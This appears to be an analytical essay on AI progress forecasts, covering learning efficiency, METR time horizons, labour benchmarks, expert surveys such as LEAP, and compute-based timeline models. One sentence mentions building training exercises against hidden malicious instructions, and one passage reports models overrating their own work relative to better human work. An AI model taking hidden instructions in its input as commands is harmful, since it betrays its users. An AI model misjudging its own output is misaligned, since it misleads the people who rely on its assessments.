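### The argument from human learning

Some writers argue that a better learning algorithm would make today's hardware more than enough for human-level AI. They call this an "algorithmic overhang", a confusing name because most people call the same situation a hardware overhang. Their main evidence is that people learn from much less data than machines do.

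Current AI systems learn from far more data than people do. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, judging by its training compute and number of weights. A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 150 million, so the model used around 80,000 times as much text. Driving gives a similar ratio. Transformer reports that Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, while a learner in Florida needs 50 supervised hours, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. That comparison exaggerates how much driving Waymo's system needs to learn, because its cars keep driving to carry passengers.

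Human learners also have advantages that these figures leave out. Evolution may have given them much of what they need for seeing and moving, and Sutskever remembers recognising cars well at five. But he points out that people also quickly learn mathematics and programming, which their ancestors had no use for, and he concludes that people have a better learning method. LeCun's comparison suggests another explanation, since a child takes in a vast amount of visual data before learning to read. Counting that data makes people look less efficient, although it is hard to see how watching the world would teach anyone to program.

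Even if people do have the better method, finding it might not make existing hardware sufficient, because the method could need little data only by doing much more computation on each example. Sutskever allows for this when he says that neurons may compute more than we think, and estimates of the brain's computing power are too uncertain to rule it out. If an algorithm matched human learning but needed more compute per example than any data centre could provide, hardware would still be the limit.

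### The bitter lesson

Researchers have often wrongly thought that AI was missing some particular ingredient. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use growing amounts of compute have repeatedly beaten attempts to build human knowledge into programs, and that built-in knowledge helps at first but later limits the program. *Transformer* describes an example from the 1970s, when AI researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if–then rules. The program could not use knowledge that the doctors were unable to put into words.

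If Sutton's "bitter lesson" is right, designing a world model or a memory by hand may waste effort, because a general learning method with enough compute will develop one. After Fable 5.2's results on RoboDojo, Alex Albert of Anthropic predicted that robots would "fall to the bitter lesson too".

However, the bitter lesson doesn't imply that today's method is the right one to scale. Somebody had to invent the transformer before anyone could scale it. Sutton himself has criticised language models for learning by imitating text instead of from the results of their own actions. One can therefore accept his lesson and still agree with Sutskever that the field needs a new way of learning, as long as it is general.

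Long tasks are perhaps the best example of a supposed limit that models have overcome. In early 2020, the longest software tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability took people a few seconds. By early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that took people about four hours. Hassabis also recalls widespread worry around the start of 2025 that developers were running out of training data, but they found ways to get more out of the data they had. Much of this progress required reinforcement learning and other changes in method, so it shows that developers can remove serious weaknesses without replacing the transformer, but not that making models larger would have been enough.

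Mathematics has produced the most dramatic results. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that in October 2026, AI models from both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

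These results are strong evidence against the view that language models can only recombine what they have read. They are weaker evidence against Hassabis's position, because he had already said in January that solving existing problems, however many, was different from coming up with a great conjecture, and the Riemann hypothesis was an existing conjecture. Still, he was talking about much easier problems at the time, and a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years must have needed some original ideas.

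The cause of these results is less clear. Pachocki links OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics to a better base model, which suggests that scaling pretraining was part of the cause. But mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because computers can check proofs, and few other kinds of work can be checked automatically.

### Tests against human work

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 had been about an hour. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

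Models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so judgement may only be lagging behind.

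Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't always reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. This finding makes the earlier growth in horizons look less impressive, but it doesn't undermine the recent growth, which has all been above half an hour.

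METR's original tasks also lacked much of what makes real jobs hard. They were self-contained and easy to score, and they rarely involved scarce resources or mistakes with lasting consequences, as Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*. METR's new set includes more open-ended work, but the 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers.

The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often an AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Human evaluators judge the results, so training to satisfy an automatic checker can't explain this progress. Even so, Fable 5.2 failed on most projects, and completing a clearly specified project is easier than holding a job, which also involves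 deciding what to do.

Epoch AI set a higher standard by testing models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models produced work good enough for an Epoch AI employee on any of the tasks. Graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, against 82% for Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's capability index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

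Epoch AI's tasks all come from one small research institute whose staff set the standard, so the result may not apply elsewhere. But it fits METR's finding that models are weakest at judging what is worth doing. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes the newsletter *One Useful Thing*, is more generous in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out most jobs, since using a computer is only part of them.

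### Benchmark horizons and company records

AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do on their researchers' everyday tasks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these results to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark scores had implied lengths of about six hours and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam concludes that charts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do, and that the gap between benchmark and real-world performance is growing.

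This result depends heavily on the choice of 80%. The top half of the table shows the success rates OpenAI published for two task lengths. The bottom half is a rough calculation from those rates. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time a task doubles in length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
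| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon at OpenAI doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR found, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the data, but the October figure agrees with Naam's estimate.

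METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 50% horizon at OpenAI. Much of that difference could come from how people time the tasks. Naam notes that METR uses generally skilled programmers, who may take up to ten times as long as someone who already knows the project. The larger gap at 80% is harder to explain this way. It suggests that agents now succeed at many long tasks but still fail at a lot of short ones, which supports Marcus's complaint about reliability.

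Success also varies widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks. Code for running models is fairly easy to test, yet it was among the agents' weakest areas, so AI does not always do well where a computer can check the answer.

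These tests show that a substantial gap remains, but not whether more compute or new algorithms will close it. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, roughly half Fable 5.2's score, but outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from a larger model and how much from better training.

A more informative study would compare models of several sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. If the larger models were steadily better at tasks such as designing tests that METR's staff found useful, scaling might eventually be enough. If size made little difference, something else would have to change, perhaps the algorithm or perhaps only the training data.

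### Data for work that is hard to check

Companies can't always get more training data by buying chips or hiring better programmers. For mathematics and much of programming, they can use compute to generate it. A model produces many problems and solutions, a program discards the wrong ones, and the developer trains the next model on the rest. This doesn't work when nobody can reliably tell good answers from bad, or when it takes years to find out which are good. Models that rate their own work above better human work, as those in Epoch AI's trial did, can't do the checking either.

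Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out the disagreement over how much a data bottleneck matters. Tom Davidson expects that once AI has automated its own research, it will soon find a learning algorithm about as efficient as a person's. It would then need only a small amount of human data to master law, medicine or physical work. He also expects money to help. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and by some guesses they use about 20% of their compute to generate data.

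Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, replies that some of the necessary data does not exist. Experts have never written down much of what they know, and no record shows how to run a company well for decades. He imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and describing their work aloud. Collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to use them would probably fail, and delays like these could lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years. More efficient learning would not supply facts that nobody has recorded or the results of experiments that nobody has run.

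Suppliers of training data already face a shortage of experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for reinforcement learning. One of its projects trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and designing the exercises requires experts in such attacks. McIntyre says a limited number of them are available to hire, and that companies that try to expand too quickly will produce poor material. Patel expects models to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

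Davidson and Reed disagree mainly about how far skills transfer. If models need separate training for each kind of work, the supply of experts will limit how fast AI spreads beyond programming and mathematics, however many chips companies buy. Fable 5.2's success at robot tasks it hadn't trained on supports Davidson's view, but the tests that models designed for METR were useless, which supports Reed's. A more efficient learning algorithm would help with both problems because models could learn more from each expert. But when a decision's results take years to appear, even a perfect learner would have to wait for them.

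## Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

Surveys give some idea of how widely researchers share views like Davidson's or Reed's. Most collect only forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. A few also include questions about what has driven progress so far, or whether today's methods will be enough, and those answers are better evidence about the software gap than the dates are.

### Early polls

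In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would be before computers showed intelligence at an adult human level. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reprints the results. Nobody chose 5 years, 1% chose 10 years, 17% chose 20, 19% chose 50 and 25% chose more than 50. These figures add up to only 62%, so they may be numbers of people instead of percentages. Either way, the most common answer was more than 50 years, which has proved much more accurate than 20 years.

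At a 2006 conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop, where the field of AI began, the organisers asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

Only six years later, Müller and Bostrom got much earlier dates from their questionnaire. Their 170 respondents, 31% of those invited, gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of HLMI and 2075 for a 90% chance. Part of the difference comes from their less demanding definition of HLMI, but they also asked different people. Two-thirds of the answers came from participants in conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, including one for researchers committed to building general AI. The 29 respondents from among the hundred most-cited AI authors gave a median of 2050 for an even chance.

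Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Artificial neural networks came fourth with 40%, faster computing hardware fifth with 37% and large datasets sixth with 36%, while 33% chose a method not yet discovered. Modern AI came from combining neural networks, hardware and data, so the experts did not see clearly where progress would come from. Some may also have misunderstood the list, because 18% ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only 4% said that HLMI would never become 50% likely.

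Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. Those who considered faster hardware important did not expect high-level machine intelligence noticeably earlier or later than the rest. Respondents' dates therefore don't seem to have come from a view about what was limiting progress, so one can't infer from a survey's median date what its respondents thought was missing.

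### Three surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led three surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, that asked researchers nearly the same questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which went to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The 352 who responded, 21% of those invited, gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years, or by 2061. The date for a 50% chance was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the survey of 2,778 researchers a little over a year later.

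The inputs to AI grew quickly throughout these years, so their growth can't easily explain why the forecast moved by one year over the first six years and then by thirteen years in fourteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the second and third surveys, and researchers were probably reacting to what they had seen these systems do. The third survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference.

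Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 tasks, and the expected dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Respondents seem to have based their HLMI dates more on a general impression of how the field is going than on the tasks HLMI involves, since otherwise the HLMI and task dates would probably have moved more closely together.

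Some of the task forecasts from 2023 already look badly wrong. Researchers expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years, write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19, and solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in 27. Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, three years after the survey, while robots still mostly do short tasks in tidy settings. Researchers had expected physical work to come first, and they greatly overestimated how much was missing in mathematics.

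The surveys also covered the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even" in all three surveys. Respondents in 2023 expected HLMI much sooner than those in 2022, but were no more confident that it would lead to such an acceleration.

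### What researchers credit for past progress

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much more slowly AI would have progressed over the previous decade with only half as much of one of five inputs: the fall in the cost of computing, researcher effort, work on larger and more available datasets, funding, or progress in algorithms.

Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. But the estimates for the five inputs were fairly close together, and respondents disagreed widely about each one. Grace and colleagues conclude that all five contributed substantially and that the results are evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver.

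Hardware may have ranked first partly because the question defined "half" differently for different inputs. For computing costs, it meant half the fall on a logarithmic scale. If chips' performance per dollar grows 49% a year, the recent rate, it grows about 54-fold in ten years. Half of that on a log scale is about 7-fold, so by the end of the decade a dollar would have bought about a seventh as much computing as it actually did. Respondents compared this with having half as many researchers, which is a much smaller cut.

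Their ranking of hardware above algorithms is harder to explain. If software accounts for 41% of the growth in effective compute, as in the earlier example, halving software progress would slow that growth by about 20%. Cheaper chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, so halving the improvement in chips would slow the growth in effective compute by about 7%.

Respondents may have been thinking of indirect effects that this arithmetic leaves out. Cheap chips let researchers test more ideas, and developers might have spent less if the chips had been worse. Chip prices also matter more to university researchers than to companies that can raise billions of dollars, and 82% of the respondents in 2016 worked in universities. Or the question may have confused people. Grace and colleagues suspect this because surprisingly many answered that progress would not have slowed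 at all, or that there would have been no progress.

Even a perfect answer would describe the past decade, not what is scarce now. All five inputs should also get similar answers if they worked only in fixed proportions, because halving any one would then halve progress. Yet adding more of just one would achieve nothing. To find the binding constraint, a survey would have to ask about the effect of extra chips or staff today, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers.

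### How wording and sampling move the dates

In the 2023 survey, half the respondents named the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half estimated its chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both formats measure the same beliefs, but the first produced a 50% chance within 17 years and the second within 34. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally to get the published date of 2047.

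All three surveys showed a gap of more than sixty years between HLMI and the full automation of labour, and in 2023 it was almost seventy. Respondents in 2016 also contradicted themselves about their own profession. They expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task within 45 years, but thought it would take 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondent had studied, to automate the work of an AI researcher. They expected the automation of surgery to take less than half as long, perhaps because people find it easier to imagine a machine doing someone else's job.

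Forecasts also vary by where researchers studied. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. In 2023, researchers educated in Asia still gave earlier dates, but the gap between them and everyone else was only 11 years. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference to forecasts in 2016.

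The people who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. After the 2016 survey, the team compared respondents with a random sample of people who hadn't responded and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country. This makes a large bias less likely, but researchers who are more interested in human-level AI are probably more willing to answer questions about it, and the team's comparison would not detect that.

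### Whether current approaches are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, conducted a survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This is the clearest evidence that most researchers think something is missing from the software, but it doesn't show how much they think is missing. A respondent could reasonably have answered "unlikely" whether they expected AGI within five years from larger models, better reinforcement learning and some form of memory, or thought the field needed to start again.

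### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), lets researchers see why experts hold these views and whether they change them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, started LEAP in June 2025 and sends the same experts new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. The institute also puts the questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics.

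LEAP avoids several weaknesses of the older surveys. Its questions have detailed rules for deciding who was right, and the institute pays people more for accurate forecasts. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their answers in writing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that questioning the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. When a one-off survey produces a different date from an earlier one, it can be hard to tell whether opinions changed or different people replied.

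The panel is still a small part of the group it is meant to represent. The institute listed about 4,000 experts, and roughly 7% of them completed at least one survey. The share was lowest for industry, at 57 out of 1,640. Murphy and colleagues gave extra weight to under-represented groups, and their main conclusions did not change. But weighting can correct only for characteristics they could observe. Staff at frontier companies know the most about unreleased models, and those with the most relevant knowledge may have been too busy to join or unable to share it.

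Background information can also influence the answers. The institute asked forecasters in what share of American working hours people would use generative AI by 2030, and told them that the current figure was 2%. That figure came from an early version of a paper whose later version implied about 4%. The median expert predicted 18%, and might have predicted more if given the higher figure.

According to Murphy and colleagues, the four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, and superforecasters expected only slightly less progress. The similarity among experts is somewhat surprising, because the panel's computer scientists know far more than its economists about how models work, which could have led them to different views on what AI still lacks. Most of the disagreement was between individuals rather than between groups. On the questions that let people express their uncertainty, 51% of the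 variation came from differences between forecasters and 49% from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

### What the panel thinks is missing

In the first survey, panellists described AI's cognitive limitations in their own words. The institute then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question, as one of its researchers explains in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the project. The institute asked what percentage of the panel's experts would consider each limitation serious at the end of 2030. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the forecasts of 277 experts and the reasons people gave on each side.

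| Limitation | Median forecast of the share calling it serious in 2030 | Why it might be solved | Why it might persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of its own knowledge, and continual learning | 55% | Few panellists expected this | Models don't know what they don't know, and no clear solution is in sight |
| Physical action | 50% | Driverless cars already cope with real streets | Robots need training data from the real world, which is slow to collect |
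| Generalisation | 50% | Synthetic data and learning while answering may help | The weakness may be inherent in the architecture |
| False statements | 35% | Models can look facts up and check their answers | Mistakes will still matter in medicine and law |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | More compute per answer and better tools keep helping | Informal reasoning about messy situations may need a new architecture |
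| Working with other AI systems | 30% | It is largely a matter of common standards | Developers have competing interests |
| Long-term memory | 20% | Ways of storing and retrieving information are improving quickly | Working for years, as a human expert does, is still difficult |

The panellists' written reasons show the split over scaling more clearly than the percentages do. Those who expected few serious limitations tended to think that "more computing power, more parameters, and more data" would improve reasoning, memory and physical action. Those who expected many often argued that the weaknesses were connected and that fixing them would take entirely new architectures.

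Experts were divided on whether continual learning would remain a widely recognised problem, with the middle half of their forecasts running from 30% to 70%. The public's median forecast was between 25% and 35% for every limitation, which suggests that most people had no strong view about which would be hardest to solve.

These forecasts date from late summer 2025, and more recent evidence supports some better than others. Continual learning is still on Hassabis's list of missing abilities. But in Andon Labs' vending-machine business, Claude Fable 5.2 had trouble with memory, which the panel considered the least serious limitation. It did very well at working out the rules of unfamiliar games, although the panel had expected generalisation to be one of the hardest problems. Two tests of one model can't settle either point, but they are a reason not to rely on the panel's ranking.

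### Forecasts about the panel's own opinions

No official statistic can settle whether AI generalises well, so the institute sometimes asks panellists to predict the panel's own answer. It can then score forecasters against that answer and pay them accordingly. But the results are easy to misread, and the institute misread some of its own in 2025.

Panellists considered three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. They predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

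A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone on the panel will recognise it, and that otherwise nobody will choose that scenario. On average, she expects 23% of the panel to choose it. Another expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. He also answers 23%, although he gives rapid progress no chance. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording in the paper and the launch post. The percentages in the table above are also predicted shares of the panel, so 55% for continual learning doesn't mean a 55% chance that it will still be unsolved.

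Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one had AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots unloading dishwashers in some homes. Panellists who expected less could only choose "slow". The institute replied that panellists were choosing the closest match. That is a fair answer for someone forecasting the vote, but the 28% average for "slow" therefore includes views ranging from steady improvement to almost none.

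### When the panel expects AGI

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth survey, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

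Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then estimated when this would happen, if it happened at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median chance of 80%. The experts' median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

The institute's headline result is that experts expect AGI by 2050, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it gives about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). With the same adjustment, the experts' other dates give roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which puts an even chance in the late 2050s. Combining medians this way is only approximate, but the correction is large enough to matter.

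This question avoids the confusion over vote shares because respondents give a probability. But it is still about the panel's opinion, not AI's abilities. An expert who expected a system to meet the definition in 2040 might give a later date because she thought her colleagues would be slow to admit it. Another might give an earlier date because she thought they would be too easily impressed. Nobody has measured how much either effect matters.

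The panel's date is later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. This is odd because HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people, which should make it harder to reach, and because AI improved enormously between the two surveys. However, the panel's definition is stricter in one way, since it requires AI to beat very good professionals. The institute also reports the median of the experts' dates, while Grace and colleagues average everyone's probabilities, which gives people who expect HLMI very soon more influence on the result. These differences may explain why the panel's date is later, but they also mean that the two dates can't show whether expert opinion has changed.

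The cost limit probably has little to do with the late date. If prices keep falling as fast as Gundlach and colleagues found, a system that cost five times as much as a person would match a person's cost within about a year. Experts who expect AGI in 2050 must therefore think something other than the cost of running it will delay it for decades. They might think the software will be hard to find, or that training it will need far more hardware than anyone can afford today. We can't tell which from the dates alone.

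### Early results

Several of the panel's forecasts can already be compared with actual results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives the coding forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the result for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

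| Question | Survey date | Median expert forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Best score on FrontierMath | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | August–September 2025 | 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
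| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

The coding result is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader noted in a comment on the institute's post, the test had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. The gap between the 14% forecast and the 33% score is therefore about three problems. Even so, AI took weeks to reach a score that the median expert had expected it to reach in five years.

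On the Millennium Prize Problems, several panellists thought 2027 was almost impossible because the prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award. That was a good reason for doubt, though it had nothing to do with AI's ability. Others argued that AI could not do creative mathematics of this kind, or that it would need a new architecture first. Those arguments have held up poorly. An event with a 10% chance sometimes happens, but this one fits the pattern of the other results.

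In all four cases AI improved faster than the median expert expected, or was on course to. All four involve mathematics or programming, where computers can check the answers, so they are not independent tests. The panel's definition of AGI also covers management, law and other work that is harder to check, so the panel could be roughly right about AGI even if it was very wrong about mathematics.

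The panel's time-horizon forecasts imply that progress would soon slow. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year requires one doubling every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. But the median expert did not expect eight-hour tasks until 2030, which is two and a half doublings from the starting point, or one every year and a half to two years. The experts seem to have extended the trend for a few months and then assumed that something would slow progress.

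The experts may have thought that longer tasks needed abilities current methods don't provide, or that companies would be unable to keep increasing compute. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years sooner than the experts did, and the public expected this in 2037. All three groups gave nearly the same forecast for the end of 2026, so they agreed on how fast AI was improving at the time but disagreed about how long the trend would last.

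The panellists' views have changed only a little so far. In both the first and eighth surveys, they estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is comparable to credit cards and level 8 to electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both averages cover the same people, so the change can't come from a different sample. By the eighth survey, they could have seen the coding result, but not the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

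## Forecasting models and their record

Anyone who builds a forecasting model has to spell out assumptions that an expert on a panel can leave vague, such as when and why progress will slow. Most models follow Cotra's biological anchors in comparing the effective compute needed to train human-level AI with a projection of how fast effective compute will grow.

### The software gap as a compute requirement

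In such a model, enough effective compute will always supply whatever today's AI lacks. Doubts about missing ideas turn into doubts about how much is enough:

years left = log(requirement / current effective compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

Tom Davidson's full takeoff model, published in 2023, used a best guess of 10³⁶ FLOP for the compute needed to train human-level AI with 2020 methods. On that scale, Grok 4's 2025 training run comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if software efficiency has tripled each year since 2020. If compute measured this way grows 15-fold a year, it would reach the requirement about six years after Grok 4, in 2031. Raising or lowering the requirement a thousandfold would move that date by about two and a half years. At the 3.6-fold growth implied by Cotra's model, the same change would move it by more than five years, so uncertainty about the requirement matters less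 when growth is fast.

Davidson's main addition was a feedback loop. He assumed that AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, with a ten-thousandth of the effective compute needed to do all of them. From that point, AI does a growing share of the research on chips and software, which makes effective compute grow faster. His median estimate for the time from 20% to 100% was about three years. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adding the loop made the median date for AGI ten years earlier, moving it to 2043.

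Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, has the same core as Davidson's model and adds a model of the economy. Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do, automation raises output, and investors decide how much of that output to spend on more chips and research. GATE is useful for estimating how much investment would make sense if a given compute requirement were right, but it can't show that the requirement is right. Neither model can represent an ability that more effective compute would never produce.

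### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates the requirement from what AI already does at work. The project, a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

The model forecasts three main milestones before superintelligence. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The third milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. TED-AI is the closest of the three to what most people mean by human-level AI, though its definition doesn't cover physical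 work.

The first version of the model relied on METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that this had huge weaknesses, since nobody knows what horizon would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite one would. They added two other measures, the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers).

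They prefer uplift and give a simple version of the calculation. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

giving May 2028. If the gain doubled every ten months, the date would be early 2030. Today's uplift is also uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 would put the date in spring 2030, while the 4× that Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey would put it in autumn 2027.

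The full model accounts for changes in compute, staff and automation, and each forecaster then adjusts the model's output by judgement. These were the results in August, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
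| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts use much the same model and evidence. Their early dates nearly agree, but their late dates are forty years apart. Lifland pushed his dates back partly to allow for mistakes in the model and partly because of data, which the model treats as improving in step with algorithms. Halstead worried that progress might come to depend on whether AI has good judgement and does what its users want, and that these qualities may improve more slowly than technical skill.

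Kokotajlo was encouraged that his forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all produced similar dates. However, he chose the inputs for each, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

### Kwa's simpler model

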